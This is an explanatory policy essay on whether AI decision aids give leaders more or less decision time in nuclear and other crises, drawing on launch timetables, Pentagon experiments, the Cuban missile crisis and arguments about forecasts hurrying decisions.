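# AI Decision Aids and Decision Time in a Crisis

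## Decision time in a crisis and the tools that advise leaders

A decision aid is software that warns of a threat, forecasts an opponent's moves, lists possible responses or recommends one, while a person still makes the decision. Armed forces have used simple versions for decades, mostly to detect missile launches in satellite and radar signals, and they now want more capable ones. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, told the Senate in March 2025 that the command would use artificial intelligence to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". The Pentagon's 2018 review of nuclear policy had not directly mentioned AI (Mishra and Reiner, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*).

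Decision time is the time a leader has to deliberate between learning of a threat and the last moment at which a response is possible. Military writers also use the term "decision space" for the time and options open to a commander or leader. Whether AI decision aids give leaders more decision time or less is disputed. If an AI system warns a president that an attack is probably coming, the warning may arrive sooner than analysts alone could have delivered it, leaving more time to think. It may also make waiting feel dangerous while the threat is still only a probability.

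### From the sensor to the order

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the satellites, radars, command posts, radio links, procedures and crews that carry warnings to leaders and orders to forces. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) cites estimates that the American network has more than 200 separate systems, most of which also serve conventional operations. China's network is simpler than the American one and has less old hardware, while India and Pakistan place nuclear decisions under bodies led by their prime ministers. In the United States, only the president can order a launch. The head of Strategic Command gives advice, as General John Hyten said when he held the post (Congressional Research Service, 2024).

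The fullest public timetable comes from Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer whom the National Security Archive (2019) describes as the most persistent and best-informed critic of the American launch posture. The timetable in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) begins with the launch of a Russian land-based missile.

| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | An infrared satellite detects the missile's hot exhaust and sends the data to the warning centers |
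| 4 | Warning teams report their confidence in a threat to North America: none, medium or high |
| 4 to 9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and connect whichever advisers they can reach |
| 9 to 10 | The head of Strategic Command describes the threat and the options, with likely casualties, and makes a recommendation |
| 10 to 15 | Ground radars pick up the missiles in mid-flight, and the teams confirm the attack |
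| 10 to 17 | The president deliberates |
| 17 to 17.5 | The president names an option to the Pentagon war room and proves his or her identity with a code |
| 18 to 22 | The war room sends the order; crews authenticate it, then target and unlock their missiles |
| 22 to 27 | American land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27 to 30 | The first Russian warheads explode |

The president therefore has about seven minutes of the half hour to decide, or a little more if the first call gets through early. *Trump and the Nuclear Codes* gives a similar figure of fewer than ten minutes, after a briefing that may last less than a minute.

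Several checks against false alarms have to fit into the same half hour. Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) describe them in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study required by Congress and carried out by the Institute for Defense Analyses, a federally funded research center. Analysts first interpret the signals and ask whether an attack makes sense given the international situation. The warning must then show up on two independent kinds of sensor that use different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and radar. Finally, officers and officials hold a conference to compare the evidence. On Blair's timeline, radar data for the second check begin to arrive only as the president starts to deliberate, so the first briefing may rest on satellite data alone.

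The timetable also limits how much time faster software could save. Three minutes pass between the satellite's detection and the first report of confidence. A program that judged the satellite data instantly, and that officers trusted at once, would extend deliberation from seven minutes to ten. It would not shorten the five minutes spent reaching the president and the advisers, and radar still could not detect a missile until it rose into view.

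Missiles from a submarine near the coast leave far less time. They can reach US territory in 15 minutes, compared with 30 for missiles from the other side of the planet, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*. In Blair's timetable, ten minutes pass before deliberation starts and about five more pass between the president's choice and the first American launch, so a 15-minute flight leaves no time to deliberate. The steps would have to shrink or overlap for the president to decide before impact. Such an attack might well target the president, and Chambers and colleagues call a strike on the national leadership the most worrying threat in terms of decision time.

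### Launch on warning

The deadline at minute 17 exists because the United States wants to be able to launch on warning, which means firing nuclear weapons after it has detected an attack but before the attack lands. Missile silos can't be moved, so if the president waits for the explosions, many of the land-based missiles may be destroyed. The United States adopted this posture in 1979, according to War on the Rocks, an online magazine on strategy, and planners estimated that a launch sequence of at least five minutes left 25 minutes for everything else.

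Writers use different names for the launch options. Jeffrey Lewis, a scholar of nuclear policy, uses the official phrase "launch under attack" for firing before the incoming missiles hit. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, uses that phrase for a launch after the first detonations and calls a launch before them "launch on tactical warning". A third option is to ride out the attack and retaliate afterwards. Hays notes that American plans contain elements of all three, and that the government is deliberately vague about which it would follow.

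Analysts disagree about how binding the deadline is. Chambers and colleagues object to the usual picture of a conveyor belt from alarm to launch. They expect the president and advisers to go back and forth between assessing the situation and working out responses, with a nuclear strike as one possible outcome but not the presumed one. They add that several administrations have had a policy of not relying on launch on warning, because missile submarines on patrol would survive an attack. In Blair's own timetable, those submarines fire between minutes 35 and 40, after the first Russian warheads have landed. A president willing to lose the silos could therefore take much longer to decide. The Council on Foreign Relations describes a proposal for the president to decide during the attack but order the military to hold the response until a set later time. Chambers and colleagues would still keep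 the option to launch promptly, because an enemy who fears it is less likely to attempt a disarming strike.

### Crises that last for days

Most crises move more slowly. President Kennedy learned of the Soviet missiles in Cuba on October 16, 1962, and announced a naval blockade on October 22, after six days of argument among his advisers. Chambers and colleagues distinguish "highly constrained" windows of minutes from "constrained" ones of hours or a few days. According to the Congressional Research Service (2021), a president during the Cold War might have had more time to assess the threat if a nuclear war had grown out of fighting in Europe or begun with a smaller Soviet strike. The political scientist Peter Feaver told PBS that a decision to attack a country before it acquires nuclear weapons could take weeks or months.

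A missile's flight time sets a deadline regardless of what anyone believes, but in a slower crisis such as a blockade, the last safe moment to act depends largely on what each side expects the other to do next. Chambers and colleagues give an example in which American intelligence might suggest that North Korea is about to move its nuclear missile launchers out of their bases, to places where they would be harder to hit. Leaders would then believe their time to act was running out, even if nothing had been launched and the launchers never moved. A forecast can therefore create time pressure, meaning a real or perceived deadline shorter than the time a person would otherwise take. Better sensors can do little to relieve this pressure because the uncertainty is about intentions.

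### Four kinds of aid

Warning aids, the oldest and most widely used kind, detect something that is already happening. Missile-warning systems apply fixed rules to sensor data to identify a launch and its path, then pass the result to people for validation, as Mishra and Reiner explain. NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack, also has a newer tool, Pathfinder, which combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture. Other warning tools are still in development or only planned. In 2024, Northrop Grumman was building machine-learning software to filter out false missile tracks by speed, shape and altitude, according to *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026). The Defense Innovation Unit's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, a Pentagon request to companies with a deadline of September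 24, 2026, asks for software that combines video, radar, satellite images and intelligence reports. The software must display a result within five seconds of receiving the data, preferably within two, and attach a confidence score to each alert.

A forecast aid estimates what an opponent will do. The same request covers "predictive threat behaviors" as well as the alerts. Drawing on contracts and official documents, The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* reports that the US military is adding AI to systems meant to predict a nuclear launch, part of an approach that planners call "left of launch". Such records are better evidence of the military's aims than of the predictions' accuracy. Political forecasting is at an earlier stage. Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, proposes that the Pentagon use language models to understand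 how a conflict might escalate.

Other software responds to a threat by generating several courses of action, and may estimate the consequences of each. Writing in 2025, Mishra and Reiner expected military systems to produce and evaluate such lists in seconds within four or five years. For a nuclear decision today, people draw up the list, largely from plans prepared in advance, and the head of Strategic Command explains it to the president. Chambers and colleagues observed in 2019 that when time is shortest, the president would get the facts by voice or video call, with less visual help than officials have when they follow a hurricane. The Air Force was then developing a display tool to improve on this.

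The last kind of tool recommends an action. An example from conventional war is Israel's Gospel system, which processes battlefield data and makes tactical recommendations. In the American nuclear procedure, a general or an admiral makes the recommendation. No public evidence shows a machine in that role, and Cotton promised in his testimony to keep a human "in the loop", meaning that a person must approve an action before it is carried out. The Defense Innovation Unit's request, however, covers missile threats in general, and its alerts are meant to support work with an analyst in the loop, work that a person only supervises, and fully automated work.

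These categories overlap. A list of options that puts one at the top is close to a recommendation, and readers have to judge a warning with a 70 percent confidence score much as they would a forecast.

Observers disagree about how far the newer AI has been integrated into nuclear command itself. In July 2025 Saltini and colleagues thought it highly likely that integration had begun, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic were working with American nuclear weapons laboratories. Laboratory research is weak evidence about the warning network, however. Two months later Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures. Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, worried more about the ordinary intelligence and planning systems around them, where AI could shape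 leaders' beliefs without their knowledge. Most of the activity has also been in those systems. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, judge that nuclear uses are "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon while it adopts AI for planning and intelligence analysis, including in the war with Iran.

### How people misuse advice

Automation bias is relying on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants, as when a duty officer skips the radar check because the launch software has been right all year. Shanahan expects it to be worst in a crisis, when time is short and the facts are unclear. The opposite fault, algorithm aversion, is rejecting automated advice that deserves to be followed. For example, a commander might see a reliable program make one mistake in an exercise and ignore it from then on.

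Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on a machine's wrong advice, as when software labels a test rocket an attack and the officer reports an attack. An omission error is failing to act because the machine gave no alert, as when the radar screen shows a real missile but the officer does not report it because the software did not flag it.

Whether trusting a tool counts as bias, or distrusting it as aversion, depends on how accurate the tool is. An officer who follows a warning system every time may be showing bias or good sense, and nobody can tell which without knowing how often the system is right. That is very hard to know for nuclear attacks, because none has happened since these systems were built.

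### Minutes available, minutes used, and the choice

Arguments about AI and decision time often conflate three questions. The first is how many minutes are available. In a missile attack, flight times, the vulnerability of the silos and the speed of the warning network determine that, and software can affect only the last of these. The second is how many of those minutes the leader uses. A president with ten minutes may decide in two because the alert looks certain or because everyone on the call seems to be waiting. The third is how far the advice determines the choice. A leader could spend all ten minutes comparing three options that a program selected, without asking which options it left out.

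A tool might give the president three more minutes through earlier warning, but also make a confident recommendation that cuts the time the president spends thinking by five. The human-in-the-loop rule does not prevent this, since a person who approves the tool's suggestion after ten seconds has satisfied it. Chambers and colleagues argue more generally that relieving time pressure is a means to better decisions, and that bad assumptions or groupthink can spoil a decision even when there is plenty of time.

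AI could affect decision time in three ways. It may add time by finding threats sooner and clearing up doubtful signals faster. GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* reports that Admiral Richard Correll, Cotton's successor at Strategic Command, expects AI to give intelligence agencies more time to warn leaders. AI may instead reduce the time available if faster machines lead commanders to expect faster answers, or if a prediction makes delay look reckless. Or it may slow decisions down because somebody has to check the output. The Defense Innovation Unit wants each result to come with its reasoning, a confidence score and a record of where the data came from. These requirements are sensible, but reading the extra material would take up part of an officer's time when there are only three minutes to report.

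## The argument that AI gives leaders more time

People who favor AI decision aids argue that staff work uses up much of a crisis before the leader starts to think, and that software could do a good part of that work faster. A time budget makes the argument easier to check:

T = W − (D + A + O + V + X)

T is decision time, and W is the window from the first detectable sign of a threat to the last useful response. The terms in brackets are the parts of that window spent detecting the sign (D), assessing what it means (A), preparing options (O), checking the machine's output (V) and executing the order (X). Supporters expect AI to shorten D, A and O.

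The following numbers are illustrative and describe no real system. In a missile attack with a 30-minute window, detection takes 2 minutes, assessment 6, options 5 and execution 7, and V is zero because there is no machine output to check. The leader has 30 − (2 + 6 + 5 + 0 + 7) = 10 minutes. If software halves the time for assessment and options, the leader has 30 − (2 + 3 + 2.5 + 0 + 7) = 15.5 minutes. The second calculation favors AI because it leaves V at zero, although any checking would reduce the 5.5 minutes gained, and W at 30, although rivals who speed up their own forces could shorten it.

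Sarah Mineiro, a defense consultant, made this case in January 2025 in a debate at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. She put the window for a land-based missile at 25 to 30 minutes, with very little flexibility (CSIS, *PONI Live Debate*, 2025). She wanted machines to classify the signals and work out the flight paths so that the president would have more of that time. Paul Scharre, who spoke against her, agreed that giving leaders more time was a good aim but doubted that a prediction would do it. He argued that leaders who do not know whether to trust an algorithm have one more uncertainty to resolve. If he is right, the president will take longer to assess the warning, even though the officers finish their assessment sooner.

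The arithmetic also depends on the steps happening one after another, but in a real attack some of them overlap. In Blair's timetable, faster staff work could let the president start at minute 5, but radar confirmation would not come any sooner, so the president would have only satellite data during the extra minutes. The president could use that time to get more advisers on the line and question them, but could not rule out a fault in the satellites.

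In a slower crisis, earlier warning can give leaders more time than faster staff work. Suppose, again only for illustration, that a rival spends ten days preparing an attack, that analysts notice after five, and that assessing the threat, drawing up options and executing the decision take a day each. Leaders then have 10 − (5 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 2 days to decide. Halving the time for assessment and options would give them 3 days, while halving the time to detection would give them 4.5. In the missile example, earlier warning could add at most two minutes.

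### Warning earlier

The US military tried to get earlier warning in the Global Information Dominance Experiments of 2020 and 2021. General Glen VanHerck, who led both NORAD and US Northern Command, which defends the American homeland, ran the experiments. They grew out of a small project in which the Pathfinder software analyzed data from the homeland defense radars. VanHerck's *New Tools to Create Time and Information* (2021) reports that only 2 percent of the information the radars collected reached the operators' screens. VanHerck wanted to shorten D by finding signs in data that the military already had. Better sensors would instead lengthen W, because the first detectable sign would come sooner.

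VanHerck's staff fed the software data from homeland radars, ship-tracking signals, satellite images, intercepted electronic signals and public sources, along with the positions and readiness of American forces. The software looked for trends and produced cues, such as signs that a competitor was moving forces, placing weapons and supplies in advance or gathering intelligence. Human operators then judged whether a cue mattered. After the third experiment, in July 2021, VanHerck told reporters that operators could set thresholds and receive an alert when a change crossed one, prompting them to point a satellite at the place for a closer look. TWZ's *The Pentagon Is Experimenting With Using Artificial Intelligence* (2021) quotes him as promising days of warning rather than minutes or hours.

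The second experiment, a wargame in spring 2021, included all 11 top US military commands. The software detected a build-up of aircraft at a competitor's base, and every command got the notice at once. Officers from several commands proposed responses, and a lead commander chose among them. VanHerck thought an analyst working by eye might have missed the build-up. However, his staff had primed the algorithms with historical data on exactly such a build-up, so the result shows only that the software could recognize a pattern it had been given.

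After that experiment, the staff ran the tools on data that had been available during a recent world crisis, which VanHerck does not name. They concluded that the tools would have produced actionable information two to three days before traditional methods did. Because they knew how the crisis had ended, they tried to avoid bias by feeding in whatever data was available instead of picking out the relevant items.

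A test like this can show that the signs were in the data and that software could find them sooner than analysts did. Two or three days would be a large gain in a crisis that lasts a week. But the test can't show how often the same tools would raise false alarms. A program that flagged every unusual movement of aircraft would also have flagged the movements before this crisis. To find the false alarm rate, the staff would have had to run the tools on quiet months too and count the alerts, and VanHerck's article gives no such count. His precaution also covers only the input data. People who knew the outcome still decided which outputs were actionable, whereas an officer during the crisis would have seen the same cue among many others. A stronger test would run the software on live data and record each warning before anyone knew what would happen. The third experiment used live data, so such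 a test was at least possible.

VanHerck thought commanders could use the extra days to move forces, raise their readiness, send messages to the opponent or leave room for diplomacy, instead of reacting to a provocation. He told Breaking Defense that the aim was to avoid wars as well as to win them. Only some of this is deliberation, since a commander with two days' notice can use the time to move forces sooner instead of thinking for longer.

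Predicting what a government will do is also harder than noticing what its aircraft are doing. In *Applying AI to Strategic Warning*, Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy (2025) reviewed the field for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, and Britain's Alan Turing Institute. They found no system that could reliably predict geopolitical flashpoints, though they mention reports that commercial software had predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine and that a US military tool called Raven Sentry had predicted Taliban attacks. Wars and coups are rare, so there are few past cases to learn from, and the records are patchy. The outcome may also depend on one person's impulsive choice, which even good secret intelligence often fails to reveal.

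AI models have improved a great deal since that review appeared in April 2025. Better models can extract more from sparse records, but they can't increase the number of past wars, and no model can detect a decision that a leader has not yet made. Balakrishnan and her co-authors were hopeful about two more modest uses: tracking the indicators of conflict more accurately and laying out possible outcomes right after a shock. They thought the second would be most valuable for regions that intelligence services seldom watch closely.

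Marion Messmer of Chatham House, a London research institute, makes a similar case for nuclear warning in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025). Messmer argues that AI might give leaders more time to decide and de-escalate because it can find patterns faster than people can. But Messmer adds that very little data exists from nuclear crises, and that a system trained on other crises could miss or misread the signals in a nuclear one. The extra time is therefore least certain in a nuclear crisis, when leaders would need it most.

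### Doing staff work faster

General Cotton expressed the best-known wish for faster staff work in November 2024, in a conversation published as CSIS's *Sea, Land, Air, and NC3* (2024). He imagined a president giving him an objective, and said he would much rather come back with options in "a couple of minutes" than in "a couple of hours". He was talking about planning, processing intelligence and knowing the status of his forces. He ruled out anything like the computer in the film *WarGames*, which takes control of the American nuclear arsenal.

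Cotton wants to save hours in a slower crisis, in which the president asks for something that the existing plans do not contain. The example can't be about a missile attack, because a couple of hours is several times longer than the missiles' whole flight.

Whether those hours would go to deliberation or to an earlier order depends on the deadline and on the president. Suppose the last useful moment to act is six hours away. The president has four hours to consider the options if the staff needs two hours to prepare them, and nearly six if it needs two minutes. The president could also reject the first list and ask for another. Three lists at two hours each would use up the entire six hours, while a dozen at two minutes each would take 24 minutes and leave more than five hours for debate. Faster preparation therefore improves the decision as well as giving the president more time to make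 it.

If there is no firm deadline, however, the president may pick an option as soon as the list arrives, and the order will go out two hours sooner. In Cotton's example, the president has already said what he wants. The two hours of staff work also create an unplanned pause in which new information may come in or the president may have second thoughts, and faster software would remove that pause.

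Military officers often describe the benefit as speed, which is at least as consistent with giving an order earlier as with thinking longer. In his Senate testimony, for example, Cotton promised to "accelerate" decisions. VanHerck listed faster decisions among the goals of his second experiment, and after the third he said that AI had cut the commander's decision cycle from days to minutes in some instances, according to Defense One's *AI Gives 'Days of Advanced' Warning in Recent NORTHCOM Networked Warfare Experiment* (2021). A shorter cycle gives commanders more time to think only if they then wait. A government that wanted the saved hours used for deliberation could, for instance, require staff to state how late a choice can safely be made whenever they present a list of options.

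Some of the time saved would come from carrying out the president's order faster. Major General Ty Neuman, the head of planning at Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs the country's nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, called speed "probably the most critical thing" at a panel in March 2025. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) reports that he wanted AI to find the fastest and most secure route for an order from the president to the crews. That would shorten the execution time, X. If execution in the illustrative missile attack took 5 minutes instead of 7, the president could decide two minutes later and the crews would still launch in time. Those two minutes would be more valuable than two minutes saved on assessment, because the president would already have the radar reports.

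Other supporters care more about the quality of the options. Peters imagines a war with China in which American planners are considering a conventional strike on a naval base on Hainan island. A model of Chinese decision-making might give a 68 percent chance of large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan, a 20 percent chance of no response, a 10 percent chance of a nuclear strike on Guam and a 2 percent chance of one on Hawaii. Planners would run the model for each option and treat the result as one input among several. Peters made up the percentages as an illustration, and the argument depends on AI predicting such reactions better than people do. The forecasts could shorten assessment if leaders accepted them, but leaders would probably be right to ask where the 10 percent came from, and that would take more time.

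Mineiro found using generative AI to help develop nuclear responses less compelling than using computers to sort through data. In the budget's terms, she mainly wanted to shorten D and A, while Cotton's example is about O. A shorter assessment brings the president into the discussion sooner, whereas preparing options faster affects the options the president chooses from, so errors there are harder to separate from the decision itself.

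### What six days changed in 1962

The argument holds only if leaders choose better when they have longer to think. The Cuban missile crisis is good evidence on this because President Kennedy secretly recorded many of the meetings, so historians can compare what his advisers said on the first day with what they said later.

Kennedy learned of the Soviet missiles on the morning of October 16, 1962, and met his advisers before noon. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, said that any air strike had to come before the missiles became operational, because the Soviets might fire any that survived. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, described two broad options: a quick strike, or a warning to the allies and to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Kennedy worried that a warning would give the Soviets time to fit the warheads. By the end of the meeting he told the group that "we're going to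 take out these, uh, missiles", according to the transcript at the JFK Library. He left open only whether to add a wider air attack or an invasion.

Two days later, on the night of October 18, Kennedy recorded a summary of the day's discussions, which the National Archives reproduce in *Leaders in Crisis*. He said opinions "had obviously switched" from a first strike to a blockade. By October 21 he had settled on the blockade. The University of Virginia Press' *Introduction to The Presidential Recordings of John F. Kennedy, Volume 4* explains that the CIA was not sure it had found all the missile sites, so a strike might leave some missiles intact, and that a surprise attack reminded people of Pearl Harbor.

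Kennedy thought the time had mattered. *The Cuban Missile Crisis, 1962*, by the political scientist Alexander George, quotes him as saying afterwards that if they had been forced to act in the first 24 hours, "I don't think we would have chosen as prudently as we finally did". Allison's *50 Years After Cuban Missile Crisis* describes private notes by the president's brother Robert, the attorney general, which leave no doubt that a choice in the first 48 hours would have been an air strike followed by an invasion. Both men had reason to be proud of the outcome, and people tend to remember such events as neater than they were. The tape from October 16 is better evidence, because Kennedy was speaking before anyone knew how the crisis would end, and it supports what the brothers said later.

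More time did not make everyone more cautious. On the first day, McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, asked whether the group was ruling out a political approach too soon. Later in the week, after a sleepless night, he favored an air strike, arguing that a blockade would not remove the missiles, according to Teaching American History's *Record of Meeting During the Cuban Missile Crisis*. General Curtis LeMay of the Air Force and Admiral George Anderson of the Navy kept pressing for military action throughout. The extra days gave advisers time to raise objections to each plan, and Kennedy then chose the blockade against the advice of much of his military. Another president might have used the same days to prepare a bigger attack.

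Waiting also had drawbacks. On October 20, Kennedy pointed out that more missiles would become operational during a blockade and that the threat would grow (JFK The Last Speech, *Appendix Minutes of NSC 505th Meeting*, 2026). A surprise strike on missiles that could not yet fire would be possible for only a few more days, while a blockade would stay possible for longer. There was also a political deadline. McNamara guessed on the first day that the secret would hold for about a week, and once it was out Kennedy would have had to explain why he had not acted.

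An American spy plane photographed the missiles in Cuba on October 14, 1962, and Kennedy learned of the photographs two days later. Faster software could have saved some of that time. But the Soviet build-up had been going on since the summer, and George notes that officials had decided on September 10 to avoid flights over western Cuba, so there were no earlier photographs of the missiles for software to analyze. George thinks it fortunate that officials eventually set this decision aside and found the missiles before they were ready, because that gave Kennedy time to deliberate at length. This supports VanHerck's case for early warning, although the main delay in 1962 came from the flight policy, not slow analysis.

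Cuba is therefore decent evidence that days are valuable in a slow crisis, where VanHerck's early cues and Cotton's saved hours would apply. But it is only one case, and nobody can know whether an air strike would have led to war. It is also weak evidence about a missile attack. Kennedy's advisers had six days in which to order more reconnaissance flights, argue, sleep and change their minds. A president with 15.5 minutes instead of 10 might have time to argue, but not to do the rest.

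### Getting the time in other ways

Even if AI gives leaders more time, it may not be the safest way to do so. In February 2025 the Federation of American Scientists held a workshop for 30 people from government, universities and think tanks. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI, paid for it. The federation's resulting report, *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), objects that nobody has tested the main assumptions behind the use of AI against changes in doctrine, reorganization and simpler technical upgrades, which might bring similar benefits with less risk.

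The time budget shows why this is a serious objection. A change in doctrine can lengthen W, the largest number in the sum. If the president gave up launch on warning and relied on the submarines, the last useful response could come hours later. Adding one hour to the illustrative window gives 90 − (2 + 6 + 5 + 0 + 7) = 70 minutes without any AI, compared with 15.5 from halving the staff work. But this change would also weaken the deterrent against a disarming strike, which is what worries Chambers and colleagues. Reorganization would save less time but have smaller drawbacks. More frequent drills or a better telephone link might save one or two of the five minutes spent reaching the president and the advisers.

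Supporters can reply that a government could do all of these things and use AI as well, and that the alternatives are no better tested, since nobody knows how an enemy would react to a change in launch doctrine. The workshop's participants did not reject AI outright. Some agreed that a longer decision window would be a benefit, while others feared that AI analyses would push leaders to decide faster. They saw little risk in older, rule-based software that merges streams of warning data, and more in AI for planning, targeting and decision support, the step that Cotton wanted to speed up.

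Strategic Command could easily make part of this comparison by running the same exercise several times, with AI summaries in some runs and only a better-rehearsed conference call in others. It could record when the president's stand-in began to deliberate, how long he or she took, and what evidence had arrived by then. The participants knew of no American guidance or metrics for comparing AI with such alternatives, but they thought there was time to develop some because much of the nuclear command network is still too old to run AI in operations.

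## The argument that machine predictions hurry and shape decisions

Critics of AI decision aids mostly accept that software can do staff work faster. They object that leaders, officers and rival governments react to the software, and that those reactions can take more time than the software saves. Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies risk, and Herbert Lin, a specialist in cyber policy, present a strong version of this view in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in October 2026. They warn that today's systems could trigger a nuclear war by amplifying people's mental blind spots, speeding up spirals of escalation and overwhelming decision-makers with information. Lin does not regard AI as harmful in itself, and writes in his conference slides *AI and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) that adding AI to an application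 does not necessarily improve or harm it.

Agahi made a milder argument in November 2026, writing for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington advocacy group. Agahi writes that AI may be good at detecting a missile launch but may lack the understanding of political and military context needed to judge whether the launch is a threat. A missile test and the start of an attack can look much the same in satellite data for the first few minutes.

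Machine predictions might hurry and shape decisions in at least five ways, and rebutting one does not rebut the others. Rivals may speed up their own forces. A forecast may make waiting look dangerous. Officials may see a percentage and overlook how rare attacks are. They may also fear being blamed for ignoring a machine more than for believing it. Finally, precautions against a predicted attack may provoke that attack.

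### Rivals speed up too

In the illustrative missile attack, with a 30-minute window and no checking of the software's output, AI raised the leader's decision time from 10 minutes to 15.5. If officers spend two minutes checking the output, the leader has 30 − (2 + 3 + 2.5 + 2 + 7) = 13.5 minutes. If faster or stealthier enemy weapons also cut the window to 15 minutes, the leader has no time to decide, because the steps other than the decision take 16.5 minutes, 1.5 longer than the window. Without AI, the steps other than the decision would take 20 minutes, 5 longer than the window.

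| Decision time in minutes | 30-minute window | 15-minute window |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 10 | −5 |
| With AI, two minutes of checking | 13.5 | −1.5 |
| With AI, no checking | 15.5 | 0.5 |

A negative number means that the order comes too late unless people skip steps or do them at the same time. With checking, the aid saves 3.5 minutes in either window, so a leader facing fast weapons is better off having it. But that leader still has 11.5 minutes less to spare than one who had no AI and faced slower weapons. If the window shrinks by more than 3.5 minutes, the loss is greater than the gain from the aid.

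The bottom row shows that in the short window, dropping the check gives the officers half a minute to spare instead of leaving them a minute and a half short. The further danger is that they would be under the most pressure to stop checking the software when they had the least other evidence.

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) predicts that boost-glide weapons will cut the decision window from the traditional 15 to 30 minutes to single digits. These weapons, such as Russia's Avangard and China's DF-27, use AI-enabled guidance to maneuver around sensors and defenses. The prediction is probably too pessimistic for a country with good satellites, which can detect the hot exhaust of the rocket that launches the weapon. Radar would detect the weapon late, however, so the president might have to decide without confirmation from a second kind of sensor. The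 Irregular Warfare Center also points to Russia's anti-satellite weapons, which threaten the satellites needed for early detection.

Supporters can reply that rivals would have built such weapons anyway. Russia put Avangard into service in 2019, years before General Cotton asked for options in a couple of minutes. If the window will shrink whatever the United States does, the right comparison is between −1.5 and −5, and giving up the aid would make matters worse. Critics therefore need to show that one side's AI causes the other side to speed up.

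Their best evidence comes from China. *Beijing Sounds the Alarm*, an Arabic article in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan (2026), summarizes a New York Times investigation of more than a hundred recent studies by Chinese military and civilian researchers. Some of the researchers fear that American AI will cut the time for a nuclear decision from the usual 15 to 30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. They think AI could help the United States find, track and destroy Chinese missiles before Beijing could respond. China would then have to adopt launch on warning or risk losing its arsenal.

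The Chinese leadership may not share the researchers' views, and people who study a threat have some reason to stress it. The researchers are also worried about software that finds missiles, not software used to brief a president. But outsiders would find it hard to tell the two apart, since both combine data from satellites, radars and other sensors. Beijing would find it very difficult to check an American promise to use the data only for warning.

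### Deadlines set by physics and deadlines set by people

No president can extend a missile's flight time, but in a slower crisis the organization itself often creates the shortage of time. If the staff updates a forecast every hour, officials may start to meet every hour. A commander who receives a list of options two minutes after asking for it may expect a choice by the end of the meeting.

A practical way to tell whether a deadline is physically fixed is to ask who could move it. If the president could move it with a phone call, it isn't physically fixed. Launch on warning is partly fixed and partly chosen, because the government can't change when the missiles will arrive but chose to have a response ready before then.

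The distinction matters because faster software is a sensible remedy when time is physically short, but a poor one when fast software helped create the shortage. *Emerging technologies and the future of strategic stability* describes how new technologies can shorten time frames and disrupt routines until people and organizations reach the limits of what they can handle. Another article from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation warns that AI in early detection could shorten decision timelines as states rush to automate their responses. It recommends using AI to create time for accurate decisions instead of rushing them. That is partly wishful for a missile attack, but a government could choose to do it in a slow crisis.

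### A forecast sets a deadline

Suppose a leader is choosing between waiting and striking first. Let p be the chance that the opponent will attack soon, L the loss if it does, and S the loss from striking first, including the war that follows. If the opponent does not attack, waiting costs nothing. The expected loss from waiting is then p × L, and striking first looks better when

p > S / L

If being attacked would mean a loss of 100 units and striking first would mean a loss of 90, because the opponent's surviving submarines would retaliate, the leader should wait unless the chance of attack is above 90 percent. If the leader believes a surprise first strike could destroy nearly all the opponent's missiles and reduce the loss to 30, the threshold falls to 30 percent. A prediction of a 35 percent chance of attack this week would then favor striking first, and its time frame would set the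 deadline.

The calculation is crude because it leaves out every option between waiting and war, as well as the value of learning more tomorrow, and both favor waiting. But it shows why critics worry about forecasts and precise weapons together. The forecast supplies p, and software that finds missile launchers lowers S. A leader who hears only that an attack is "possible" has nothing to put into the formula and may keep asking questions. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) found that access to AI nearly eliminated people's willingness to withhold an answer in experiments with difficult questions and deliberately wrong AI advice.

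This was the main issue in a 2026 debate about "left of launch", the military phrase for stopping an enemy missile before it takes off. The methods include cyberattacks, sabotage and strikes on launchers. The New Republic traces the first public use of the phrase to a 2014 memo between the heads of the US Army and Navy, who wanted a cheaper and more sustainable approach to missile defense. The idea has since become part of Golden Dome, President Trump's planned shield of satellites and interceptors, which is expected to cost $185 billion. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the program, told the Washington Examiner that "left of launch counterattacks" would be a core component. Russia and China protested in a joint statement that the project encourages the development of ways to destroy missiles and their supporting infrastructure before launch.

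CSIS has published an argument that AI could improve left-of-launch operations by analyzing data in real time and detecting threats better, although with significant risks of miscalculation and escalation. The New Republic's article stresses the risks, including less time for the phone calls and meetings that now slow an escalation. It cites job advertisements, including one from General Dynamics for an AI engineer at Strategic Command, but these do not show that a general would recommend a strike because of a forecast.

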